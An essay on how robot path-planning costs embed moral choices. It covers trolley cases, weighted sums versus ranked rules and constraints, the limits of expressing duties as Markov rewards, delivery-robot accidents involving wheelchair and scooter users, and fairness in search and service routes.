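Defenders of trolley cases mostly agree that they are poor predictors of the situations cars will face. Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Roff quotes, uses them to test assumptions about whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. He also holds engineers more responsible for a bad answer than a driver in an emergency, because engineers have time to think.

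Goodall, despite his criticism, gives a good example of such a test. Suppose a car follows the principle of maximising overall safety and must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car will always hit the one with the helmet, since he is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to penalise him for taking care. Either the car should ignore helmets or the principle needs amending, which is worth knowing even if no car ever faces the choice.

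In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill several pedestrians. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him and save them. Keeling presumes that the car is permitted to brake, so harm can't be the only thing that matters. He is arguing against a paper that calls avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. His reading is a little uncharitable, since a main goal need not be the only consideration, but the example counts against anyone who wants a car simply to minimise harm.

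The planners in this report would mostly brake because of which collisions they count, not because of a moral argument. The Munich planner counts only collisions between its own car and other people. It leaves out the motorcyclist's collision with the crowd, so braking adds nothing to the path cost and accelerating adds a great deal. By excluding other people's collisions, the engineers have in effect distinguished between doing harm and allowing it. This distinction is crude, because the path cost also doesn't favor helping when helping would be easy.

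LaCroix accepts that dilemmas can reveal which features of a case drive people's reactions, but objects to using them as benchmarks for machines. A benchmark in machine learning is a set of problems with a score for getting them right. A dilemma has no agreed right answer, so researchers who want a score use what most people chose in a survey such as the Moral Machine. The score then measures agreement with the people surveyed, but a manufacturer could advertise it as a measure of ethics.

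Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action. One picks the option that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. Keeling also concedes to the critics that cars can't work like this, because they don't know everyone's chances and engineers don't build them to follow such rules. He defends the use of trolley cases by designers while they decide what a car should take into account. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, still treats the value of the comparison as an open question among philosophers.

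### The answer already in the costs

The best argument that trolley cases bear on what robots do is that a planner ranks harmful trajectories along with harmless ones. It will therefore select a trajectory in a trolley case whether or not anyone intended it to resolve such cases.

Suppose a car is certain to hit two people if it drives straight and one if it swerves, and each collision would do harm of 0.5.

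| What the cost measures | Straight on (two people) | Swerve (one person) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks | 1.0 | 0.5 | Hits the one |
| Greatest individual harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Average difference in risk | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |
| Sum of risks, with 60% off for the two because they broke a traffic rule | 0.4 | 0.5 | Hits the two |

If the two people change places with the one, a car that minimizes the sum of risks stays in its lane. It hits the one person in both arrangements, because the formula doesn't distinguish swerving from driving on. Foot would also have had her tram driver hit the one. Under Lawlor's rule, the car instead stays in its lane in both arrangements.

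The cost based on the greatest individual harm is the same for one victim as for two, so something else has to break the tie. If the planner also penalizes sharp steering, the car would stay on course and hit two people rather than swerve and hit one. The Munich planner avoids this because it ignores comfort and travel time when every trajectory leads to a collision. Without its responsibility term, its equality and worst-off terms both tie in this case, and total risk decides.

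An engineer who picked any of these formulas has answered, perhaps unknowingly, a question that philosophers have argued about since 1967. Goodall reproduces an example from a patent awarded to Google, in which a car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic lights and could change lanes for a better view. The patent lists what might go wrong and gives each event a magnitude and a probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, being hit by an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and losing the camera's present view 10. Hitting one pedestrian therefore counts as much as being hit by five oncoming vehicles or losing the camera's view ten thousand times. Goodall notes that these figures are only examples, but any real table would also need figures, and they would imply how to weigh harm to people inside the car against harm to those outside it.

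A fair reply is that if a car never has to hit either two people or one, what its path costs imply about that case does no harm. A formula for shoe sizes also gives a size for someone ten metres tall, but shoemakers can ignore it because nobody is that tall.

### The same choice over millions of trips

The reply fails because the numbers determine where a car drives even when there is no emergency. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car to reduce the expected damage. Nobody is in any particular danger, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars can expect slightly more crashes than truck drivers, which they never agreed to.

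Some writers call this a statistical trolley problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that for every billion miles driven, collisions with trucks seriously injure two of the automated car's occupants and collisions with small cars seriously injure two of their drivers. Moving over reduces the occupants' injuries to 1 and increases the small-car drivers' injuries to 2.5. For a fleet that covers ten billion miles a year, this means ten fewer injured occupants and five more injured small-car drivers. A car that minimises the sum of risks would move over, because total injuries fall from 40 to 35, but one that minimises the risk to the worst-off group would not, because the highest rate rises from 2 to 2.5. The two formulas also give different answers for the certain collision, but this situation arises on every motorway journey.

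*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) starts from the premise that everyone agrees automated cars should save lives. In the motorway example, moving over reduces total injuries, but that doesn't settle whether it is fair to the drivers of small cars.

Choosing a lane position still differs morally from pulling a trolley lever. Nobody can identify the five extra victims in advance, each driver's added risk is tiny, and some of the same people will benefit when they ride in an automated car themselves. Nyholm and Smids's point about risk applies here, since people accept small risks of injury from strangers but would never accept certain injury. Both choices raise the questions of who bears the danger and whether reducing the total justifies moving it onto someone else.

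A hospital robot can raise that question even if it never faces an emergency. Suppose it always drives along the side of the corridor with the patients' chairs, to leave the middle free for staff and beds. If each pass had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a patient, a robot that made 40 passes a day would injure someone about once in 68 years. A thousand such robots would injure about 15 patients a year, and each case would look like an ordinary accident.

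## Whether moral duties can be written as costs

At w = 1, the hospital robot takes the 28 m detour to avoid the patient's chair. If building work lengthens the detour to 60 m, the corridor's path cost is still 30, so the robot drives past the chair. It changes its route because the detour has become less convenient, even though the patient is no more comfortable with a robot that close.

At any finite weight w, the robot passes the patient whenever the detour is longer than 20 + 10w metres, so raising w only raises that threshold. Many moral duties don't seem to work like this. A porter who has promised not to wheel trolleys past a patient at night may break the promise in an emergency, but not because the other corridor is longer.

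### Very large weights

The crudest remedy is to make the weight very large. At w = 1,000, the robot would pass the patient only if the detour were longer than 10,020 m, and no hospital has a detour that long. A finite weight can therefore work as a prohibition inside a single building.

However, a huge weight also magnifies small penalties. Suppose the robot could pass the patient at a distance where the penalty is 0.1 instead of 10. At w = 1,000, that still adds 100 to the cost, so the robot would drive up to 100 m farther to avoid something the patient would hardly notice. An engineer could set all small penalties to zero, but would then have to decide how close is too close. It may then be simpler to write that limit as a rule.

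### Constraints that leave no path

A constraint is a condition that a path must meet, even if breaking it would lower the path's cost. A robot that must never come within 1 m of a patient can't pass one in a narrow corridor, whether the detour is 60 m or 6 km. If there is no detour, the planner finds no path and the medicine doesn't arrive.

*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that got stuck in this way. It had to stay 0.8 m away from every point its laser scanner detected, which closed every narrow passage. The robot got through after the researchers replaced the fixed distance with an ellipse around its body that reached 0.9 m to the front and back but only 0.45 m to the sides. The first rule was stricter than its purpose required, since a long, thin robot needs less room at its sides. The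 obstacles in this test were not people, however, and if a rule about patients closes a corridor, reshaping it may give up some of the protection it provided.

Another option is to soften the constraint. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) compares several ways of writing the same safety rules. With hard constraints, the program could find a plan that met them only about 90% to 92% of the time. Otherwise, the robot fell back on a simpler controller that balances attraction to the goal against repulsion from obstacles, so even the strict version weighed progress against distance when the rule was hardest to keep. Slack variables, which let the robot break a rule for a penalty, removed these failures. But the penalty is a weight, so the robot will break the rule when enough convenience is at stake.

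*CoCoNav* (2026) uses both methods. It plans with soft no-go regions around people and adjusts the size of those regions to reach a chosen error rate. It then checks the finished plan, and if the plan fails the check, the robot switches to a certified fallback.

### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem, a drawback of strict safety rules in crowds. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

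Trautman and Krause argued that robots freeze in crowds because their planners assume people will keep to their paths whatever the robot does, when in fact people make room. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was going to walk might find no gap wide enough in a dense crowd, so they argued that bad or uncertain predictions have little to do with the problem. *TASC* (2026), a study of service robots in crowds, still describes freezing as a problem for planners that don't account for people making room.

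A planner that relies on people to make room can keep moving, but it leaves them part of the work of avoiding a collision. That seems fair in a busy station, where pedestrians make room for one another, but it isn't fair to the patient in the chair, who can't step aside. Before relaxing the constraint, the planner would need information about which people can move.

### Ranking the aims

Lexicographic ordering ranks the aims without setting how much of one is worth giving up for another, and it doesn't leave the robot without a permitted path. A lower aim counts only between options that tie on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. If keeping away from patients ranks above keeping the path short, the robot takes the detour whether it is 28 m, 60 m or 600 m. If there is no detour, it drives past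 the patient because that is the best path available.

The trouble is that exact ties are rare. A 900 m path with a penalty of 0.100 would beat a 20 m path with a penalty of 0.101, so length would hardly ever matter. An engineer might therefore treat penalties within 0.1 of each other as tied, but this can leave the planner without a best path:

| Path | Closeness penalty | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|
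| A | 0.16 | 20 |
| B | 0.08 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 40 |

Paths A and B tie on closeness, so A is preferred because it is shorter. B and C also tie, so B is preferred to C for the same reason. But the penalties of A and C differ by 0.16, which is too much for a tie, so C is preferred to A because its penalty is lower. Each path therefore ranks below one of the others. Sorting the penalties into fixed bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, prevents this cycle. However, penalties of 0.099 and 0.101 then fall into different bands, so the path with the slightly lower penalty is preferred no matter how much longer it is.

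Such a ranking also cannot be written as a single-number cost if closeness and length both vary continuously. Each level of closeness would need its own interval of numbers to hold all the possible lengths, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of closeness than fractions, so the intervals cannot all fit.

In practice, this obstacle disappears because a computer stores closeness in discrete steps. If the smallest step is 0.1 and no two paths in the building differ by more than 500 m, any weight on closeness above 5,000 gives the same choices as ranking closeness above path length. So a cost can express a strict priority, provided someone has checked how much path lengths in the building can differ.

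### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe nuTonomy's system of ranked rules for self-driving cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the time spent above 45 km/h, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. For unavoidable collisions, they suggest counting the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

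The system counts one outcome as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules are ranked in a single list, this is lexicographic ordering. The system does not classify any outcome as infeasible, so if every outcome is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

Some rules can be left unranked relative to each other. In one example, a stationary obstacle partly blocks the car's lane. The top rule is to get past it, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Between them are two unranked rules, to stay in the lane and to leave enough clearance. Squeezing past inside the lane is then neither better nor worse than crossing the line, and developers can leave the choice open or add a ranking. In the tests, the car crossed the line when clearance ranked higher and squeezed past when lane keeping did. A weighted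 sum can't leave two aims unranked, because any pair of weights sets how much of one aim makes up for a loss in the other.

Strict priority has a different weakness, which appears in another test. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs almost 13 m to stop and will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and will hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed.

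With only these two rules, the car would accept any crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a scrape that was its own fault. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their rulebook, which should prevent the worst of these choices. But the top rule is then disproportionate in the same way, because the slightest improvement in safety outranks any gain on the rules below it.

Developers also end up using weights again as the rulebook grows. The company's software used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Each group would average about 17 rules, and rules of equal rank are usually combined with a weighted sum. Developers can add a new rule without disturbing existing priorities only if they put it at the bottom, so they have to reconsider the ranking if they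 discover an important duty late.

### The price of a moral constraint

The approach of Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keeps the task and the ethics in separate parts of the program:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

Here π is a policy, which specifies what the robot does in every situation. V measures how well the robot does the task, and ρ is a test that each policy passes or fails. Lindner and colleagues' permissibility tests are also pass-or-fail, but they check a finished plan, whereas this program searches for the best policy that passes.

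Each of the three tests tried was loosely based on a moral theory. The "divine command" test forbids any chance of entering certain states. The "prima facie duties" test adds up the expected penalties for neglected duties and requires the total to stay within a tolerance. The "virtue ethics" test allows only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same situation.

The team then measured the "price of morality", its term for how much worse a car performs its task with a moral constraint than without one. In these simulated drives across a city, performance is essentially travel time.

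| Moral constraint | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | Task 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: also slow down among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious driving | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue: also avoid highways and busy places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

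These prices look high partly because the unconstrained car drives at 10 mph over the speed limit. The first row reflects only the effect of not speeding. Slowing down among pedestrians adds only 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points. The virtuous car in the fifth row has the same prices as the obedient one in the second, apparently because the two constraints lead to the same driving, so the names of the theories matter less than what the developers put in them. The 94% comes from taking a different route that avoids highways, the school and the college.

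The tolerance sets a strict limit on the total neglect of duties but allows trade-offs within that limit. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road when there are few pedestrians, because the total stays within the limit.

Seven planning and robotics experts also tried to give a car the same moral requirements in two ways. Defining duties for the separate constraint took them 24 minutes on average, and every resulting policy was optimal and met the requirements. Editing the car's rewards took 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting policies were suboptimal or failed to meet the requirements. The sample is tiny, and the task suited the separate constraint. One requirement allowed a certain kind of fast driving "at most once in expectation", which is easy to enter as a tolerance but awkward to express as a reward.

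The divine command test would be harder to use in a hospital. It requires zero probability of reaching a forbidden state, which is feasible when the state is the car's own speed. But a patient may stretch out a leg at any moment, so forbidding the robot to touch patients would rule out nearly every movement near them. Somebody has to choose a limit above zero, like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner, and decide what it applies to. Suppose the limit is 0.001 per plan and the robot has a 0.0006 chance of bumping each of two patients. A single plan that takes the robot past both has a risk of about 0.0012, which is over the limit, but if the robot plans the same trip in two stages, with one patient in each, both stages are under it.

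### Compromises that no weight selects

Prices have another limit, which has nothing to do with how much the robot is willing to give up. Suppose the hospital robot can choose among three paths:

| Path | Length (m) | Closeness penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 10 | 20 + 10w |
| Middle | 32 | 5 | 32 + 5w |
| Long | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The middle path halves the intrusion for an extra 12 m, and a considerate porter might well choose it. The robot prefers it to the direct path only if w is above 2.4, and to the long path only if w is below 1.6, so no weight makes the robot choose it. At w = 2, the middle path costs 42 and the other two cost 40 each. As an engineer raises w past 2, the robot switches from the direct path to the long one.

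The three paths lie on a Pareto front, meaning that switching from one to another improves one aim only by worsening the other. Minimising a weighted sum selects only paths where the front bulges towards low values on both aims. Weights between 1.6 and 2.4 would select the middle path if it were 28 m long, but at 32 m it lies where the front curves inward, so no weight selects it.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) shows an indoor robot with a path between obstacles that no weighted sum can select. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) notes that researchers commonly model people's preferences about robot behaviour as weighted sums. If patients prefer such a path, a weighted sum can't represent their preference, however much data the researchers collect.

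Both studies recommend taking the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. At w = 5, the direct path then scores 50, the middle path 32 and the long path 40, so the robot takes the middle one. But this method ignores the smaller term. Another 32 m path with a penalty of 6 would also score 32, although it is worse for the patient and no shorter. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) adds that each set of weights still yields only one compromise, and proposes a planner that approximates the whole Pareto front in a single search. People could then see the available compromises before anyone sets a weight, but somebody would still have to choose one.

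An engineer could also square the penalty. At w = 0.2, the costs are then 40, 37 and 40, so the middle path has the lowest cost. The limit therefore applies to weighted sums, which many planners use, but not to costs in general.

### Any moral theory as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers claim that a ranking of outcomes can express much more, including moral theories other than consequentialism. Consequentialism holds that an action is right if and only if it leads to the best available outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to "consequentialise" another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as that theory. If this always works, every duty has a counterpart in a ranking of outcomes, which an engineer could hope to turn into costs.

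*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's method, which is to build whatever matters in a moral theory into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, the broken promise gets a "lexically prior" negative weight, which no amount of other good can outweigh.

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives another version, which represents a ban on lying by assigning infinite disvalue to each agent's own lies. In a planner, this makes two lies no worse than one, because twice infinity is still infinity. It also gives a one-in-a-billion chance of lying the same expected cost as certainty. The lexical version can at least rank two lies as worse than one.

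Brown only requires a consequentialist version of a moral theory to give the same verdicts, not the same reasons. Even by this lenient standard, he shows that three kinds of theory cannot be consequentialised. The first gives different aims to different people. For example, Robert Nozick held that rights are side constraints, so you may not violate one right even to stop someone else from violating two. If the choice is between a world in which only you violate a right and a world in which only I do, you ought to choose the second and I ought to choose the first. No single ranking can put each world above the other.

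The difference between a cost and a side constraint matters little for a robot with its own cost function, which can include only that robot's actions, but it matters more for a fleet. A program that minimises the total number of queues its ten robots cut will send one robot through a queue if that keeps two others from cutting queues. A side constraint on each robot would forbid this, so the engineers have to decide whether to treat the fleet as one agent or ten.

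A moral theory is also hard to express as costs if it allows dilemmas in which everything a person can do is wrong. A complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has a best one, and under consequentialism, choosing it is right. A planner likewise always returns a lowest-cost path if any path exists. Engineers can add an alarm for cases where even the lowest cost is very high, but the alarm is a separate judgment from the ranking.

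Brown's last group includes theories that accept less than the best. Suppose a hospital accepts any route at most 25% longer than the shortest one available. With routes of 26 m, 30 m and 36 m, the limit is 32.5 m, so the 30 m route is acceptable and the 36 m route is not. If the 26 m route closes, the limit rises to 37.5 m and the 36 m route becomes acceptable. But if each route has a fixed cost and only the lowest is acceptable, the 36 m route can never become acceptable while the 30 m route is open. This matters less for a robot, which takes only one route and doesn't need a list of the others it could have taken.

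Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, because a doctrine that could restate every rival theory in its own terms would be empty. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that even standard rivals such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist being restated in this way.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Computer scientists have a related result about rewards, which are costs with the sign changed. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who knows what she wants a learning program to do and has to convey it through rewards alone. The rewards are "Markov", meaning that they can depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. The designer may specify the task as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving,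 or a ranking of whole trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One example is the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid. The robot can choose any of four directions, as long as it sticks to it. No reward based on position and movement can make these four ways of behaving better than all the others.

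A simpler version with two corridors shows why. Suppose a robot should keep to the same side in both, so that people know where to expect it, but it doesn't matter which side. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, and left-right and right-left are not. Each side of each corridor has a fixed cost, and a trip costs the sum of the two it uses. Then

$$c(LL) + c(RR) = c(LR) + c(RL)$$

because both sides of the equation contain the same four costs. If each inconsistent trip cost more than each consistent one, the right-hand side would be larger than the left. So no choice of costs can separate the acceptable trips from the others.

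Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in very small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed with a reward. Their programs can efficiently determine whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, find one. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A hospital may therefore find costs that work for its robot in one building and different costs that work in another, but no single set that works in both.

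*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the subject to multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the robot could do as well as what it does. A duty never to block the only way out of a room seems to be modal, because the robot can break it even if nobody tries to leave.

The usual workaround is to add memory to the state. If the state records which side the robot chose in the first corridor, the planner can penalize switching sides in the second. But recording ten yes-or-no facts about the past multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and someone has to know in advance which facts will matter.

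### A promise, a queue and a rescue

Suppose a robot tells a visitor it will come back in ten minutes to guide her to a ward. Five minutes later, its location, battery charge and waiting deliveries are the same as if it had made no promise. The costmap is also identical in both cases. For the promise to affect what the robot does, the engineer has to record it and add a penalty if the robot doesn't return within ten minutes. The record must also be deleted if the visitor says she no longer needs a guide.

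The charge raises the same question as the 60 m detour. If the charge is finite, enough routine deliveries will outweigh it. If the promise has strict priority, the robot will keep it even when that leaves a patient without urgent medicine. Ranked rules can express the sensible order, which puts emergencies above promises and promises above routine work. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) combines such a ranking with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. In that language, "if the robot has promised, it eventually returns" is a condition on the whole plan, so nobody has to divide it into charges for individual cells.

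A robot needs to remember less to respect a queue than to keep a promise. A path cost for entering from the side is enough to handle ordinary queue-jumping. This cost is Markov, meaning it depends only on the robot's present position and next move. But it wrongly penalizes a robot that leaves its place to let a hospital bed through and then returns. That robot makes the same move as a queue-jumper, but is entitled to do so because it had already been waiting.

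To weight harm done more heavily than harm allowed, the program must first check whether the harm would still occur if the robot did nothing, much as the do-no-harm test does. In Winfield's example of a person walking towards a hole, bumping into her has a danger score of 4 and letting her fall in has a score of 10. If avoiding harm that the robot causes takes strict priority over preventing harm that it allows, the robot must let her fall. If harm done counts double instead, the bump costs 8 and the fall 10, so the robot saves her. But with the same weights, the robot would also knock over a bystander, at a cost of 8, to save someone else from the hole. Most people would see a difference between bumping into someone for her own sake and for a stranger's, but the cost function won't reflect it unless somebody adds a term for it.

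## Harms that the cost function misses

A robot that would knock over a bystander to save a stranger at least counts the bystander's fall as a cost, but many harms are left out of the calculation. For a planner to avoid a harm, somebody must have included it in the cost function, the sensors must detect whoever would suffer it, and the penalty must be high enough to change the route. Robots on pavements and in shopping centres have already failed in ways that bear on each condition.

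### The vase and the kerb ramp

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made a vase the standard example of a side effect. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A robot with a costmap would steer around a vase on the floor because its laser scanner would detect it. But the robot could still catch a tablecloth and pull a vase off the table.

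Nobody can list every vase, so researchers have looked for general penalties on changing things. One of these, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018). It compares the present state, s, with the state s′ that would exist if the robot had done nothing:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s', x) - R(s, x),\ 0\big)$$

S is the set of possible states, and R(s, x) is how easily the robot could get from s to x, where 0 means it can't. Once a vase is broken, the robot can't reach any state in which it is whole, so the penalty rises even though nobody wrote a rule about vases. This works only if the robot's description of the world includes the vase, because otherwise the states with and without it would be the same.

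A relative reachability penalty would miss one of the best-known complaints about a pavement robot. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a Starship delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she was heading for. In her essay *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, she described being stuck in the road as the lights changed. The university paused the trial. The robot would have incurred almost no penalty for blocking the ramp, because it could drive off at any moment and reach every state it could have reached before.

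Ordinary path costs also miss this harm. On a costmap, waiting in a cell for a minute adds no more cost than driving straight across it. The cost in Trepella and colleagues' personal-space formula does accumulate over time, but with the same settings as before, it is only 0.0001 per step for a robot standing 3 m from the nearest person. The harm depended on two facts that neither formula includes: the robot was on the only ramp, and a wheelchair can't climb the kerb beside it.

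### A collision with a stationary robot

Mark Chaney, a therapist and disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 when a Serve Robotics delivery robot got in his way. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Viral collision of delivery robot and man in mobility scooter*, 2025) that it blocked him wherever he moved, then crossed the pavement to cut him off. The robot braked and he ran into it. He says his scooter has malfunctioned since.

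Serve's account is close to Chaney's. The company said that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then detected a nearby pedestrian and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Serve expressed regret and promised improvements. The two sides seem to disagree about whether the robot then reversed. According to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, Chaney said that the robot also backed into him, while the news aggregator Particle.news reports that Serve denies it reversed.

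The robot had detected Chaney, and Serve had already built in a rule about giving way. But the prediction was wrong, and stopping, the supposedly safe response, made things worse. Stopping is safe when a pedestrian also has time to stop, but it puts a new obstacle in front of someone who is already accelerating to get past. Chaney told CBS News (*West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*, 2025) that he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches.

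An emergency rule that treats zero speed as safe overlooks collisions in which something hits a stopped robot. A better harm formula, such as the Munich planner's, would count them. It uses the speed at which two parties come together, so a scooter at 2 m/s that hits a parked robot counts the same as a robot at 2 m/s that hits a parked scooter.

### People and glass that the sensors miss

If the hospital robot fails to detect the patient in the chair, the closeness penalty is 0, so the corridor's path cost is 20 + 1,000 × 0 = 20, even at a weight of 1,000.

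In July 2016, a Knightscope K5, a patrol robot weighing about 136 kg, collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His parents said that it hit his head, knocked him down and ran over his foot without stopping. Knightscope said that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into it and fell as it stopped. If the parents are right, the robot failed to detect or respond to him both before and during the collision. If Knightscope is right, it detected him in time to swerve, so the case is poor evidence of a missed detection, although the company also said that the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert when he hit it.

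There is better evidence that detection is worse for some people than for others. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 test in which leading pedestrian detectors missed children considerably more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors and also found that they missed children more often. These detectors are old by now and the size of the gap may have changed, but a child still fills less of the camera image than an adult at the same distance, which is one likely cause of the gap.

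An overall accuracy figure can hide a higher miss rate for children. Suppose a detector misses 10% of adults and 20% of children, and one person in twenty is a child. It then misses 10.5% of people overall, close to the rate for adults alone. Frequent updates help less than one might expect because misses tend to come together. A child half hidden by a pram is just as hard to detect in the next image. If each miss were independent, a robot would miss the same child in five consecutive images only about once in 3,000 times (0.2 to the fifth power).

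Glass causes similar trouble. A Serve robot crashed through the wall of a bus shelter in Chicago, as 404 Media reported in *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. A Coco robot hit another shelter. In Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*, Coco called its crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries and said nobody was hurt. One remedy is a sensor that uses sound, which doesn't pass through glass. Serve's immediate remedy was to make its robots slow down near bus shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Slowing down wherever panes are likely doesn't require the robot to detect them.

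Outsiders often can't easily tell what failed. A lawsuit described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* alleges that in 2023 a Starship robot at Arizona State University suddenly reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant and knocked her down. Her lawyers argue that the software and sensors were defective, and that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. A missing sensor reading would have produced the same collision as a missing cost, and if the operator was steering, the path costs may not have contributed at all.

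### Whom a path serves

Even a planner that detects everyone can distribute a robot's benefits badly. Brandão and colleagues simulated a drone looking for survivors after a disaster in Oxford, using the 2011 census for the number, age, ethnicity and gender of people in each place. The drone starts from a fire station in the city centre. A thorough search of the square kilometre around the station finds many people, but more than half of them are aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city. This imbalance arises without any programmed preference for students, because they live near the drone's base while older people, who may need help sooner, live farther out.

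To say what would be fairer, the team translated several theories of justice into conditions on a path. Suppose a hospital robot that offers help to patients can follow one of three daily schedules (the numbers are invented):

| Schedule | Visits to ward 1 | Ward 2 | Ward 3 | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 6.16 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 6.61 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.00 |

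A planner that maximises total visits picks A. The Rawlsian rule maximises visits to the least-visited ward, so it picks C. A sufficientarian rule guarantees each ward a minimum, and if that minimum is three visits, B is the plan that meets it with the most visits overall. The prioritarian rule also picks B, because it gives each extra visit to a ward less value than the one before, for instance by adding up the square roots of the wards' visit counts. A hospital could instead fix the ratio of visits between wards according to how ill the patients are, which Brandão and colleagues call affirmative action.

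For the drone, they mainly tested demographic parity, which requires the people found along a path to have the same mix as the whole population:

$$p_A^{\zeta} = p_A$$

Here ζ is the path and A is a characteristic such as age. The left side gives each age group's share of the people found, and the right side gives its share of the city's population. The team measured unfairness as the distance between the two, with 0 meaning perfect parity.

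One of the planner's paths found slightly more people than the thorough search and was considerably less unfair, because it went through crowded districts of both younger and older residents. Every further step towards parity meant finding fewer people, and no path reached it exactly. Across the range of paths, people aged 20 to 24 made up between 17% and 22% of those found. The study counts everyone who lives under the path as found, which no real search would achieve, but the comparison doesn't depend much on that.

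### Why fairness does not fit in the cells

Standard planners add up a cost for each cell, but parity depends on the whole path and can't be split into separate cell costs. Suppose half of a city is young and half is old, and each group lives in its own district of 100 people. A path through both districts finds exactly the city's mix. But if the planner assigns each district a cost based on how far its residents differ from the city average, both districts get a high cost, and the planner rates this perfectly fair path among the worst. Keeping to one side in two corridors raises the same kind of problem, because the cost of a step depends on the steps before it.

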